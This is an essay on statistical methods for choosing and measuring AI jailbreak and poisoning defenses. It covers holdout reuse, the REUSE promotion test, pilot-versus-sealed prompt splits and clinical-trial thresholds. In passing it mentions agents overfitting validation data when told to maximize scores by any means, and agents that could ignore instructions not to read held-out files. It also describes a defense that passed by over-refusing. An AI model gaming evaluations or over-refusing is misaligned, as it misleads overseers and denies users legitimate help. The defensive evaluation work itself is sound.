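To check that the test could fail, Bertran and colleagues then tried to cause overfitting. They let the agents read individual validation examples, told them to maximize the validation score by any means, and shrank the validation set on five datasets. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was now more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. Rebuilding from a 128-token prompt failed in all 38, and in six of the other 64. The agents had mostly trained on the validation examples, which can't fit in a short prompt. A team that keeps dozens of small lucky changes overfits more subtly, so the test may not catch every case of that kind.

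A safety team could apply this idea by giving a two-sentence description of its filter to someone who has never seen the pilot attacks and asking them to rebuild it. If the filter depends on a long list of phrases from the pilot, the rebuilt version would perform badly. But with only 100 prompts, even a filter with a short description can owe much of its score to luck. For example, an instruction to block requests framed as bedtime stories takes a few words and might block five pilot attacks.

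The mathematical guarantee is also weak for small test sets. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the general bound for a 32-token prompt is about 20 percentage points with 5,000 items and 62 points with 500. Bertran and colleagues consider this bound loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely. The bound covers only the rebuilt model, so a successful rebuild is evidence about the original model but does not certify it.

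### REUSE and the cost of each promotion

Teams need to know whether a new version is better than the current one more often than they need its exact score. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, September 2026) introduces REUSE, a procedure for making this decision. In each round, developers or an AI agent propose one or more candidates. REUSE compares each candidate with the current version on the same hidden items and reports only which candidate it promotes, if any.

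REUSE compares each candidate filter with the incumbent using a paired sign test. The test ignores attacks that both filters stop or both miss, because these don't show which filter is better. It counts the rest as wins (attacks that only the candidate stops) or losses (attacks that only the incumbent stops). If the candidate is no better, its chance of winning each counted attack is at most one half, so the chance of 15 or more wins in 20 is no higher than the chance of 15 or more heads in 20 fair coin tosses. REUSE promotes a candidate only if the coin-toss probability for its wins and losses is below a limit. If several candidates qualify, it promotes the one with the largest gain.

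The limit depends on how much the developers could have learned. In round t, after p promotions and with K candidates a round, each comparison receives

α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)],

where α is the total error probability for the whole search and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose p promotion rounds from the t − 1 earlier ones. The first two factors spread the error over rounds and numbers of promotions, and ensure that the total never exceeds α however long the search lasts. The other two count the possible histories and the candidates that each one leads to.

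With α at 0.05, the first round with one candidate gets 0.05 / (2 × 2), or 0.0125. By round five, with four candidates a round and one earlier promotion, there are 16 possible histories, because the promotion could have come in any of four rounds and gone to any of four candidates. Each history leads to four new comparisons, for a total of 64, and each comparison gets 0.05 / (30 × 6 × 64), or about 0.0000043.

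Sun and colleagues' experiments used half of each share for the sign test and the other half for a lower bound on the size of the improvement. With this split, a candidate with no losses needs at least eight wins in the first round and 19 in round five. If the incumbent misses 10 of the 100 pilot attacks, no candidate can win more than 10, so REUSE could not promote even a perfect filter in round five.

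With 500 hidden attacks and an incumbent that misses 50 of them, promotion in round five is possible but difficult. A candidate that lets through five attacks the incumbent stopped must stop 33 that the incumbent missed, which lowers the attack success rate from 10% to 4.4%. An ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level would require 13. The team can relax the requirement by comparing its four candidates on development data first and submitting only the best. K is then 1, each comparison's share is 16 times larger, and stopping 15 attacks the incumbent missed is enough if the candidate lets through none that the incumbent stopped.

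Some of this severity is probably unavoidable. Sun and colleagues construct a developer who sees only promotion decisions and still defeats rules that are too lenient. In each round, the developer combines a small real improvement with a feature that is useless in general but may happen to suit the hidden items. If the candidate is promoted, the developer learns that the feature does suit them. After enough promotions, the developer combines these features into a candidate with no real gain, much like the vote among arbitrary rules. If the evidence required grows too slowly with the number of promotions, that candidate will almost certainly pass. The proof covers a class of rules that compare a standardized average with a threshold. The sign test is close to that class but not in it.

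### What the REUSE experiment found

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a task with no attacker, predicting from map data whether a patch of forest has one particular type of tree cover. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes a round to the settings of a standard classifier. Each run had 200 rounds, and the researchers repeated it with 30 random seeds. They called a promotion false if the new version was no better than the old one on 50,000 examples that no method had used. With 2,000 hidden items, four of the eight methods gave these results:

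| Promotion rule | False promotions, all runs | Promotions per run | Final gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score among the candidates | 75 | 13.0 | 7.04 points |
| 5% test on each candidate | 4 | 6.4 | 6.45 points |
| Bonferroni correction | 0 | 1.3 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 0 | 3.2 | 7.02 points |

Taking the best score led to a false promotion about one time in five, but most of these mistakes were small, and later real gains outweighed them. The final model was as good as the one REUSE produced, so in this task REUSE made individual steps more reliable without improving the end result. Reliable steps may matter more for a defense, because a team may deploy any of the intermediate versions.

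Most of REUSE's advantage over Bonferroni in the table seems to come from the large development set, which few safety teams have. REUSE first screened candidates on 20,000 development examples, and in a separate set of ten runs it used the hidden set only about four times per run. The Bonferroni rule, which divides the 5% error equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons, tested every round's candidates on the hidden set. When Sun and colleagues made a variant of REUSE that also tested a candidate in every round, it averaged 1.0 promotions per run, fewer than Bonferroni. With 10,000 hidden items, the variant averaged 3.3 and Bonferroni 6.5.

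Another of their experiments is closer to a safety team's situation. They cut the development set to 500 examples, loosened the screening so that poor candidates would get through, and used a hidden test of 10,000 items. Over ten runs, REUSE rejected all nine candidates that offered no real improvement and made 47 promotions, none of them false. A version that promoted every candidate that passed screening, without using the hidden test, made six false promotions. A hidden test is evidently useful when the development data are weak, although this one had 20 times as many items as the development set.

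REUSE can also certify a minimum total gain from the hidden data alone. With 2,000 items, the better of its two methods certified 3.1 points on average, less than half the actual gain of 7.0. The certified gain did not exceed the actual gain in any run.

### Using these procedures on attack prompts

All the proofs assume that the hidden items are independent draws from the population of interest. If a filter's 19 wins all come from two role-play scripts, the evidence is closer to two independent wins than to 19. A cautious team could treat each attack family as one item, which the candidate wins if it stops more of that family's prompts than the incumbent does. Under the coin-flip model, the chance of winning all 10 of 10 families is about one in a thousand, which is low enough to promote the candidate in the first round of REUSE but not in the fifth.

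Even with independent prompts, a valid promotion means only that the new filter stops more attacks of the kinds in the hidden set. An attacker who studies the new filter may get past it more easily than past the old one, and neither noise nor a smaller error budget protects against that.

Developers also want to read the attacks that succeeded, since these often show what to fix. But a short paragraph of English contains roughly 500 bits of information, at about one bit per letter. Allowing for 500 bits of feedback raises the margin on 500 prompts to 59 percentage points, which is too wide for the guarantee to be useful. The team can read every failure on its pilot prompts, as Thresholdout's analyst can with her training set, but it cannot read failures on the hidden prompts if it wants to keep the guarantee. If a hidden failure exposes a dangerous weakness in a filter already in use, the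 team should probably read it anyway, fix the filter and accept that the set can no longer support the guarantee.

A yes-or-no answer can cover more than one measure. The colleague with the hidden data could return "improved" only if the attack success rate fell and the false refusal rate rose by no more than one percentage point. The number of possible answer histories stays the same, which avoids most of the leakage from reporting several criteria separately. The margins must still allow for errors in both rates. Sun and colleagues leave controlling secondary measures, such as safety and cost, to future work.

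Keeping the test data secret matters as much as the statistics. Bertran and colleagues kept the validation files out of the agents' workspace because the agents could easily have ignored an instruction not to look. They also point out that a language model may have memorized public test data during training, which would bypass any limit on feedback. This is a real possibility for attack prompts copied from public collections. The bound also no longer holds if a team chooses its limits after seeing the answers.

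### Buying fresh data and retiring the old

The simplest safe method is to collect a new holdout set whenever a candidate defense depends on earlier holdout results. According to Dwork and colleagues, this was the only safe method known before 2015. The team tests on the new set once, reports an ordinary confidence interval, and then adds the set to the development data, where anyone can read the failures and use them to improve later defenses.

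Testing on fresh data requires more prompts for the same precision. Suppose the example team has 500 prompts and wants to run five tests with a total error probability of 5%. If it splits the prompts into five fresh sets of 100, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 16.3 points for each test. If it reuses all 500 prompts for five submissions with one-bit answers, the margin for each record is at most 8.4 points. To get 8.4 points from fresh sets, it would need about 374 prompts for each test, or 1,870 in all. With 50 tests, each fresh set would have only 10 prompts, too few for a useful estimate.

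Fresh test sets require more prompts, but they give the team exact scores, let it read every failure, and remove the need to guard a hidden set for months. They can also include attacks that appeared after the team wrote the earlier sets. Fresh sets are probably the better choice for a team that tests a handful of versions before a release. One-bit answers make more sense for an automated search that tries hundreds of candidates, because people would not read most of the failures and a new set for each candidate would be too expensive.

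Retirement has to be permanent, and the replacement set needs new attack families rather than old scripts with new crimes.

A team can combine the two methods by using a hidden set for one-bit answers until it reaches the limit, then opening that set, learning from the failures and starting on a new set. Sun and colleagues mention periodically refreshed sets as a future extension of REUSE. The example team could also split its 500 prompts, using 250 for one-bit answers and keeping the other 250 sealed for a single final test. At a true attack success rate of 10%, this would raise the standard error of the final estimate from 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points. The final result would need no correction for what the team learned from the first 250, provided the two halves shared no attack families.

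## Which decisions a pilot can support

A team can use its pilot for any decision at all, provided the final estimate comes from data independent of the pilot. Suppose the example team picks one of its 20 filters from the pilot results, whether by careful ranking or on a whim. The filter it picks has some true attack success rate. The 500 sealed prompts played no part in the choice, so for this filter they are an ordinary random sample:

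E[score on the sealed set | pilot results] = true rate of the chosen filter.

This holds for every possible set of pilot results, so it also holds on average over all of them. The team can report an ordinary confidence interval without adjusting for the other filters it built or might have built, because no sealed result influenced which one it tested.

The team must settle on the filter, the grader and any rule for excluding prompts before it opens the sealed set, and it can test only one filter there. If it tests the pilot's top five and reports the best, the winner's curse will bias the result again. The effects of some pilot decisions also carry over to new prompts. For example, a grader that the team made too lenient during the pilot will still be too lenient on the sealed set.

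A careless pilot may lead the team to choose a poor filter, even if the sealed set then gives an accurate estimate of that filter's performance.

### What each use costs

Using a pilot to find faults in the procedure has the fewest drawbacks. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether scaffolds, software that wraps a model in extra steps such as planning or review, change the model's scores on safety benchmarks. He first ran about 130 cases per configuration, roughly 5% of the planned data, to check that the pipeline worked. He discarded the results and based no hypothesis on them, so the pilot's only drawback was the effort of running it.

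Two faults still reached the main data collection. The scaffolded models could write only half as much text as planned, and the items meant to measure sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) tested factual knowledge about AI instead. A pilot that only checks whether the software runs will miss such mistakes, so someone also has to read the settings, the items and the answers. Gringras read answers next to their scores in a later experiment and found a text-matching bug that had created a false gap of 48 percentage points.

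A pilot can also help a team decide how many prompts the final test needs. If the rate is 10%, an interval of 2.5 percentage points either side takes about 550 prompts. But the team should not base this calculation on the winner's pilot score. If all 20 filters let through 10% of attacks, the best of them will let through only 4.8 of the 100 pilot prompts on average. Using a rate of 4.8%, the team would calculate that 281 prompts are enough, but at the true rate they give an interval of 3.5 points either side. The team can use the average over all 20 filters instead, because picking a winner doesn't bias it. If the winner is better than average, the team will test it on more prompts than it needed.

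A small pilot is a good way to rule out clearly bad candidates. A filter with a true rate of 25% will let through at least 20 of 100 prompts about 90% of the time, while a filter with a true rate of 10% will do so in about one pilot in 500. Ranking the remaining filters is much harder, and a team that ranks close candidates on 100 prompts is choosing partly at random. If one filter has a true rate of 8% and another 10%, and their results are independent, the better filter scores better only about 64% of the time and worse about 27% of the time. Using a pilot to discard or rank candidates doesn't bias a final estimate made on fresh data.

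After the team tunes the chosen filter to fix its pilot failures, the filter's score on those prompts provides almost no evidence, so the team cannot use it to decide whether the tuning helped.

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks and tunes defenses in one automated search. It repeatedly attacks a model and uses the successful attacks to train a safer version. In each round it tries combinations of attack data and training methods in short pilots, ranks them on a small validation set, and gives the best two a full training run. For one model, Qwen3.6-27B, it compared three pilots on 50 attacks of a type called H-CoT, which tampers with a model's reasoning. The attacks succeeded 15, 8 and 15 times (30%, 16% and 30%). Chance could plausibly produce a gap of that size. After full training, the winner's rate rose from 16% to 26%. The winner's curse predicts a rise like this, although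 Zheng and colleagues point out that the mix of training data and the number of training steps had also changed.

They then trained the model further and chose a version that let through 4% of the H-CoT attacks over one that let through 8%, a difference of two attacks. Their final H-CoT result for this model is also 4%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that these validation prompts overlap with the final evaluation, so the result is not independent evidence. Their result on X-Teaming, in which other models attack over several turns of conversation, is more convincing because X-Teaming was not among the validation sets. The success rate of these attacks fell from 80.5% to 17.0% on 159 harmful behaviors.

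### Hypotheses that come from a pilot

Pilots often suggest new hypotheses, but the results that suggested a hypothesis cannot also confirm it. Gringras ran exploratory probes with 50 cases per condition, separate from the pilot he discarded. In the main model he probed, accuracy on a bias benchmark fell steadily as the instructions to review answers for bias got stronger. He turned this and related patterns into predictions, registered them publicly, and tested six models on 300 questions from each of two benchmarks.

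The strongest instructions lowered accuracy on the bias benchmark in all six models, by 2.3 to 22 points. But accuracy fell at every step from the weakest to the strongest instructions in only two models, and the pattern was first seen in one of those two. Gringras says that the earlier probes make the results less of a prediction. The registered plan also called for new questions, but all 600 came from the main dataset. He therefore presents the results as descriptive and did not run the registered tests. That seems right, but the drop in the other models is still useful evidence because most of them were not part of the original observation.

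A pilot can also suggest a hypothesis through a comparison that turns out to be worthless. In *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, Moutesidis (2026) studied whether an AI agent that looks for security holes in web applications produces better reports when a second model checks each finding first. His pilot compared five versions of the agent, with three runs each, and his first write-up called the main comparison "clean". He then instructed a language model to find fault with the pilot.

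The review found that the scoring rules had been fitted to the titles of findings from the same 15 runs. Changing how the evidence was packaged moved the full version from worst to best. The prompt for another version had told the agent that it was part of a controlled experiment. The write-up had also emphasized that every run of the full version outscored every run of the version without the check. If two versions do not differ, their six scores, three from each, can fall in 20 equally likely orders, and two of those orders separate the versions completely. Five versions make 10 pairs, so chance alone would produce one complete separation on average, and the pilot had one.

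After discarding the comparison, Moutesidis pursued the same question with a new test of the check alone. He ran the agent 10 times with the check and 10 times without it, and fixed the measures and statistics before the first run. With the check, the agent withheld a median of two findings per run as false, compared with none without it (p = 0.00003). The median share of reported findings that were genuine was also higher with the check, at 47% compared with 35%, but a language model judged which findings were genuine, and human review is still pending.

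The new runs were independent of chance variation in the pilot but used the same practice application, so they support a claim about that application only. A later study of 40 runs added a second application. Nearly every finding reported on the second application was genuine with or without the check, so the study could not show whether the check also improves accuracy there.

### Why pooling brings the bias back

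Adding the pilot results to the final test raises the sample from 500 prompts to 600, but it makes the winning filter's rate look lower than it is, because the team chose that filter for its low pilot rate. If all 20 filters have a true rate of 10%, the winner lets through, on average, 4.8 of the 100 pilot prompts and 50 of the 500 fresh ones. The pooled rate is 54.8 out of 600, or 9.1%.

The pilot understates the rate by 5.2 points and makes up a sixth of the pooled data, so the pooled estimate is 0.9 points too low (a sixth of 5.2). Adding more fresh prompts reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it. With only 100 fresh prompts, the pooled rate would be 7.4%.

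Pooling reduces random variation, but not enough to make up for the bias. The root-mean-square error, which reflects both, is 1.34 points for the fresh prompts alone and 1.43 for the pooled data. The effect on the confidence interval is worse. With the pooled data, the upper end of a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval falls below the true rate about 8% of the time, when it should do so at most 2.5% of the time. In those cases, the team claims more protection than the filter provides.

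### Clinical-trial designs that keep first-stage data

Patients are expensive to recruit, so medical statisticians have worked out ways to include early data in the final analysis without this bias. The simplest is an internal pilot, in which researchers use the first part of the final sample to decide how large the whole sample should be. They can often do this blinded, estimating how variable the outcomes are without learning which treatment is ahead.

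A team can keep a pilot blinded when it compares two filters with the paired sign test that REUSE relies on. After the first 100 prompts, a colleague reports only how many the two filters disagreed on. If there are eight disagreements and the team wants 40, it plans for 500 prompts in total. When the filters are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favor either one, however many there are. The test therefore stays valid when the team chooses the sample size from the number of disagreements, and the team can include all 500 prompts in the test. Blinding is impossible when a team measures a single filter, because the variance of an attack success rate depends on the rate itself.

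If the team wants to see the first-stage results before planning the second stage, it needs a combination test. It calculates one p-value from each stage and combines them by a rule it chose beforehand. *Adaptive Survival Trials* (2014) gives the version that Bauer and Köhne published in 1994, which declares success when

−log p₁ − log p₂ > k.

This is the same as requiring the product p₁ × p₂ to be below a fixed limit, which is 0.0087 for a 5% chance of error. When the hypothesis under test is true, a valid p-value falls below any number x with probability at most x. The second stage uses new data, so its p-value has this property whatever happened in the first stage and however the team reacted. *Seamless phase II/III clinical trials using early outcomes* (2019) explains that the combined statistic therefore has a known distribution even if the design changes. According to *Anytime-valid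 testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026), researchers must fix the first-stage design and test before the trial begins but can choose the second-stage design afterward.

Suppose the team has one finished filter and wants to show that its attack success rate is below 10%. In the first stage, six of 100 attacks succeed. A filter with a true rate of 10% would do at least this well 11.7% of the time, so p₁ = 0.117. Encouraged, the team cuts the second stage from 500 prompts to 250, and 17 attacks succeed, which gives p₂ = 0.051. Neither p-value is below 0.05, but their product is 0.0060, which gives a combined p-value of 0.037, so the team can claim a rate below 10%.

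A product gives both stages equal influence, which is wasteful when one is much larger. The usual alternative converts each p-value to a position on the bell curve and takes a weighted sum:

Z = w₁Φ⁻¹(1 − p₁) + w₂Φ⁻¹(1 − p₂), with w₁² + w₂² = 1.

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the team succeeds at the 5% level if Z exceeds 1.645. *A pragmatic adaptive enrichment design for selecting the right target population* (2020) sets the squared weights in proportion to the planned sample sizes. For planned stages of 100 and 500 prompts, the weights are 0.41 and 0.91, which gives a Z of 1.98 and a combined p-value of 0.024 in the example. The team must keep these weights even though it cut the second stage to 250 prompts, because changing them after seeing p₁ would let the first result affect its own weight.

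This flexibility reduces power, the chance of detecting a real effect. In the comparisons in *Some Notes on Blinded Sample Size Re-Estimation* (2013), the product rule typically had 3 to 4 percentage points less power than an ordinary test, and up to 7 points less in some cases.

### Keeping the data after choosing a winner

A select-the-winner design tests several candidates in the first stage and takes only the best to the second. Selection makes the winner's first-stage score too good and its p-value too small, so the team must correct that p-value before combining it with the one from the second stage. *Improving the Power of Economic Experiments Using Adaptive Designs* (2021) sets out the steps for treatments that share a control group. Researchers first calculate a p-value for every group of treatments, testing the hypothesis that no treatment in the group works. They then select treatments,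 collect new data on them, and combine the p-values from the two stages. To claim that a treatment works, they must reject the hypothesis for every group that contains it.

The Šidák correction is one suitable choice. *Adaptive Phase 2/3 Design with Dose Optimization* (2024) applies it to a choice between two doses. For 20 filters, it replaces the winner's p-value, p, with 1 − (1 − p)²⁰. The group of all 20 is then always the hardest to reject, so the team only has to check that one.

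Suppose the winning filter let through two of the 100 pilot attacks. The p-value for testing against a true rate of 10% is 0.0019 before correction and 0.038 after. In a small second stage, six of 100 fresh attacks succeed, which gives p₂ = 0.117. The product of the corrected p-value and p₂ is 0.0045, so the team can claim that the filter's rate is below 10%. The second stage alone would not have supported that claim.

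More often, keeping the pilot data makes the claim harder to prove. If the winner let through five pilot attacks, about what luck alone would produce, its corrected p-value is 0.69. The second stage would then need a p-value below about 0.013 instead of 0.05. The team must choose in advance whether to count the pilot data, so it cannot drop them after seeing that they weaken the result. With 20 candidates and a small pilot, using only fresh data is usually simpler and probably better.

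These designs also require every filter to stay unchanged after the first stage. If the team reads the winner's failures and adds a rule, p₁ applies only to the old filter, and only the fresh data provide evidence about the new one. Clinical researchers rarely face this problem because a drug does not change in response to bad trial results, but developers often change filters. A valid combined p-value lets the team use all the data to test whether the rate is below 10%, but the pooled estimate of 9.1% is still biased.

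### Dividing a fixed budget

A team with a limited supply of attack prompts has to divide them between choosing a defense and measuring it. Suppose it has 600 prompts in all, one of its 20 filters has a true rate of 5%, and the other 19 have a rate of 10%. If the filters' results are independent and the team breaks ties at random, the possible splits compare as follows:

| Pilot / final prompts | Chance of choosing the 5% filter | Average true rate of the chosen filter | Final 95% interval at a 5% rate |
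|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 550 | 29% | 8.5% | ±1.8 points |
| 100 / 500 | 49% | 7.5% | ±1.9 points |
| 200 / 400 | 76% | 6.2% | ±2.1 points |
| 240 / 360 | 83% | 5.9% | ±2.3 points |
| 400 / 200 | 96% | 5.2% | ±3.0 points |

The example team's split of 100 pilot prompts and 500 final test prompts looks unbalanced here. With this split, the team misses the best filter about half the time, and the interval is only slightly narrower. Moving 140 prompts from the final test to the pilot lowers the chosen filter's average rate by 1.7 points and widens the interval by only about 0.3 points on each side. Moving another 160 lowers the rate by a further 0.6 points and widens the interval by another 0.8 points on each side.

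The best split depends on how different the candidates are, which the team doesn't know beforehand. If all 20 filters are equally good, a large pilot is wasted, and if one of them stops nearly everything, 50 prompts are usually enough to find it. Each pilot prompt also takes more work than a final-test prompt. With 240 pilot prompts, the team has to run and grade 4,800 attempts across the 20 filters, compared with 360 in the final test.

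*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) proposes the same 40/60 split for comparing models. Its first study gave 84 prompts to each of 10 models and scored how far they complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 1. Among the models with enough graded answers, scores ranged from 0 to 0.033. The planned follow-up would use 600 adversarial prompts and 600 harmless ones. The researchers would pick the models that look most and least risky on 40% of the prompts, then compare only those two on the other 60%. They would keep the 60% locked until they had fixed the pair of models, the scoring, the exclusions and the analysis code.

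Picking the two most extreme models inflates the apparent gap between them, since one has probably been unlucky and the other lucky. The locked prompts remove that bias. Eslamimehr would claim a wider gap only if the lower confidence bound on the new difference exceeded 0.033. He has not yet run this study, and it would compare models without testing a defense. But a team could choose among filters in the same way, keeping each attack family entirely in one part or the other.

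For WildJailbreak, a large public collection of jailbreak prompts, Zheng and colleagues chose among training methods on 128 requests and tested the final models on 2,000 others. The larger set gives a precise final estimate, but 128 requests can distinguish only methods that differ a lot. If a model already stops nearly all of these attacks, the choice would depend on one or two requests, so ReSI switches to the harder H-CoT attacks when the starting attack success rate is below 5%. Harder prompts can make a small pilot more informative, but there were only 50 of them and the final evaluation used the same kind of attack, so the researchers needed a second set of H-CoT prompts that they had not used for selection.

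## Setting thresholds in advance for advancing a defense

After the pilot, the example team has to decide which of its 20 filters to test on the sealed prompts. If it sets the standard after seeing the scores, it can justify almost any choice. To prevent this, before running the pilot, the team can write down an advancement threshold, which is the result a candidate must reach to go to the next stage.

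Clinical researchers call such rules progression criteria and use them to decide whether a pilot should lead to a full trial. The pilot-trial extension of the *CONSORT 2010 statement*, a reporting standard for medical trials, gives the example of a training program for family doctors. The researchers wanted at least half of the practices they contacted to join and at least 70% of the doctors to attend all three workshops. *Determining sample size for progression criteria for pragmatic pilot RCTs* (Lewis, Bromley and colleagues, 2021) shows how to calculate the cutoff and the sample size together, and the method works equally well for filters.

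### From two rates to a cutoff

The team starts by naming two attack success rates. One is the worst acceptable rate, say 15%, which a filter has to beat. The other is a rate worth pursuing, say 5%, at which the team would be sorry to lose the filter. It then chooses α, the tolerated chance of advancing a filter whose true rate is 15%, and β, the tolerated chance of dropping one whose true rate is 5%. If X is the number of successful attacks among n prompts, the team needs the smallest n with a cutoff c such that

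P(X ≤ c) ≤ α when the true rate is 15%, and

P(X ≤ c) ≥ 1 − β when the true rate is 5%.

Both probabilities come from the binomial distribution. No simple formula gives n and c, but a short program can find them. For c = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the program finds the smallest n that meets the first condition and checks whether the second also holds.

| Chance of advancing a 15% filter (at most) | Chance of dropping a 5% filter (at most) | Prompts | Advance if at most |
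|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 60 | 5 succeed |
| 5% | 10% | 76 | 6 succeed |
| 5% | 5% | 93 | 8 succeed |

The number of prompts a team needs depends more on the gap between the unacceptable and good success rates than on the error chances. Lewis and colleagues' tables cover the case where a filter that stops 80% of attacks is unacceptable and one that stops 90% is good. If the team accepts a 5% chance of advancing an unacceptable filter (α) and a 10% chance of rejecting a good one (β), it needs 112 prompts, and the filter has to stop at least 97. With the same error chances, the team would need about 380 prompts to separate 85% from 90%.

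The example team already has 100 prompts, so it only has to choose the cutoff. If it accepts a 10% chance of advancing a 15% filter, the highest cutoff it can use is 10, because a cutoff of 11 would raise that chance to 16%. The rule "advance if at most 10 of 100 attacks succeed" then works as follows:

| True attack success rate | Chance that the filter advances |
|---|---|
| 5% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 58.3% |
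| 15% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 0.6% |

The rule works well for separating filters with a true rate of 5% from those with a true rate of 20%, but passing does not show that a filter's true rate is below 10%. A filter at exactly 10% passes more often than it fails, and one that just passes could plausibly have a true rate of 17%.

These chances assume independent prompts. If the 100 prompts come from 10 attack families of 10, with the correlation of 0.3 used earlier, a 15% filter passes roughly a quarter of the time instead of a tenth.

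### Why a screen can be lenient

Suppose all 20 filters have a true rate of 15% and the team tests each one independently. Each filter then has a 9.9% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.099)²⁰, or about 88%, and on average about two will pass. If the filters share the same 100 prompts, they will tend to pass or fail together, which lowers the 88% somewhat but doesn't change the average.

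This is tolerable as a screening result. Filters that pass are then tested on the sealed prompts, where a bad filter will almost certainly fail. For example, to claim at the 5% level that the true rate is below 10%, the team could require that at most 38 of the 500 sealed attacks succeed. A filter with a true rate of 15% would meet that requirement less than once in 100,000 tries. But a good filter that fails the screen is never tested again, so the team should worry more about β than about α at this stage. If one of the 20 filters has a true rate of 5% and the other 19 have a rate of 15%, about three will pass on average, and the good one will nearly always be among them.

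If the team published the pilot result as its final claim, nothing would catch the error. Even though all 20 filters are bad, the team would have an 88% chance of announcing at least one as good. Lowering the cutoff to five would cut that chance to 3%, but the team would then reject a 5% filter 38% of the time.

Lewis and colleagues cite the statistician David Schoenfeld's suggestion that preliminary tests of whether a treatment works could use an α as high as 25%. Their own method is only for feasibility measures, such as how many patients stick to the treatment. Medical pilots are usually too small to test whether a treatment works, because treatment effects tend to be modest. Using attack success to screen filters is closer to testing a treatment than to measuring feasibility, and it is defensible only because the team is looking for a large difference. A pilot-sized test would usually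 be too small to detect a drop in attack success from 12% to 10%.

### Two measures at once

A filter that blocks everything would pass the rule above, so the team needs a limit on false refusals too. Suppose the worst acceptable false refusal rate is 10% and 3% would be good. With 100 harmless requests, the team could advance a filter only if it blocks at most five of them and lets through at most 10 attacks.

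Lewis and colleagues recommend that the worst-performing measure decide the outcome. *Protocol for a multicentre randomised controlled trial of STeroid Administration Routes* uses this kind of rule for a trial of steroids for sudden hearing loss, which continues unchanged only if recruitment is on target, at least 90% of patients keep to their treatment and fewer than 5% drop out.

The team doesn't need a stricter α for two tests, because a filter must pass both. A filter with a 15% attack success rate passes the attack test at most 9.9% of the time, however few harmless requests it blocks. But requiring both tests makes good filters more likely to fail. A filter with a 5% attack success rate and a 3% refusal rate passes the attack test 98.9% of the time and the refusal test 91.9% of the time, so it passes both about 91% of the time if the results are independent. Adding more tests lowers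 this further. Lewis and colleagues calculate that a good candidate would pass all of five independent tests, each with 80% power, only 33% of the time.

A master's thesis by Yingyan He (2026), *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, shows what the second measure can detect. The thesis tested a system that answers questions about UK building rules by searching a document store where an attacker had planted false passages. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value, omitted the correct one and was not a refusal. The full three-layer defense met the threshold for attack success. But every version with the layer that checked answers against their sources met it by refusing 69 to 80% of the poisoned questions. On a clean document store, that layer lowered accuracy by up to 74 percentage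 points. The thesis had also limited lost accuracy to five points, and no version with this layer came close to meeting that limit.

### A fixed cutoff or a fixed improvement

A cutoff of 10 successful attacks in 100 does not account for how strong the attacks are. If the pilot attacks are weak and succeed against the undefended model only 8% of the time, a filter that does nothing will pass 82% of the time. The team could instead require the filter to lower the attack success rate by at least 25 percentage points. But a filter that cuts the rate from 60% to 35% would then advance even though more than a third of attacks still succeed, and no filter could pass if the undefended rate were below 25%.

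An improvement is also harder to measure than a single rate, because both rates being compared are uncertain. If attacks succeed 40% of the time without the filter and 10% with it, the difference has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points when each rate is measured on a separate set of 100 prompts, compared with 3 points for the filter's rate alone. Measuring both rates on the same 100 prompts reduces the standard error to 4.6 points if the filter never causes an attack to succeed.

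He's thesis combined the two approaches by requiring the attack success rate to be at most 10% and at most half the undefended rate. Planted text beat the undefended system 22% of the time, and half of that is 11%, so the 10% limit is stricter. An attack on the system's map of related concepts succeeded 14.7% of the time, so the limit would be half of that, or 7.3%. This seems the best kind of rule for most defense pilots, because a defense can't pass just because the attack was weak, or by greatly reducing a very high success rate that still ends up above 10%.

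### A middle zone and interim looks

With a single cutoff, 10 successes can lead to stopping and 11 to continuing, though the evidence is almost the same. Many clinical pilots instead use a traffic-light system, in which green means continue, amber means change something first, and red means stop. *Informing efficient randomised controlled trials* (Avery, Williamson and colleagues, 2017) recommends this system over a simple choice between stopping and continuing.

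When a filter's result falls in the middle zone, the team can collect more data. Suppose the team advances a filter if at most seven of 100 attacks succeed and drops it if 13 or more do. If from eight to 12 succeed, the team runs 100 new attack prompts and advances the filter if at most 20 of all 200 attacks succeed.

| True rate | Advances under the single cutoff | Advances with a middle zone | Needs the second 100 prompts |
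|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98.9% | 99.8% | 13% |
| 10% | 58.3% | 55% | 60% |
| 15% | 9.9% | 3.1% | 24% |
| 20% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | 3% |

The extra prompts go mostly to filters whose rates are close to 10%, where one batch isn't enough to decide whether a filter should advance. With 20 independently tested filters at 15%, the chance that at least one advances falls from 88% to 46%. This works only if the team fixes the zone beforehand. If it reruns only the filters it likes, those filters get an extra chance to advance.

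A team may also want to check results before a batch is finished. Suppose it checks after 50 prompts, advances the filter if at most five attacks have succeeded, and otherwise continues to 100. A filter that lets through 15% of attacks will then advance 24.5% of the time instead of 9.9%. Checking after every 20 prompts is worse, because 40% of such filters will advance at the first check, having let through two attacks or fewer.

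An early look barely raises the chance of advancing a bad filter if the team requires stronger evidence at the halfway point. The team might advance a filter after 50 prompts only if at most two attacks have succeeded, drop it if at least nine have, and otherwise apply the usual rule at 100. A 15% filter then advances 10.3% of the time, only slightly more than with no early look. More than half of the 5% filters and about a third of the 15% filters would need only 50 prompts. Dropping a filter early never increases the chance of advancing a bad one, so a team that only wants to save computing time can stop early only to drop filters.

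### When no candidate passes, or several do

If none of the 20 filters passes, that is useful evidence that none is as good as a 5% filter, which would fail only about 1% of the time. If the team then gives in to the temptation to accept 12 successes, a 15% filter will pass 25% of the time, and at least one of 20 such filters will pass 99.7% of the time. A better plan, written down in advance, is to study the failures, build new filters and test those on fresh prompts. The plan should also limit the number of rounds, since a team that keeps going until something passes will eventually get a lucky pass.

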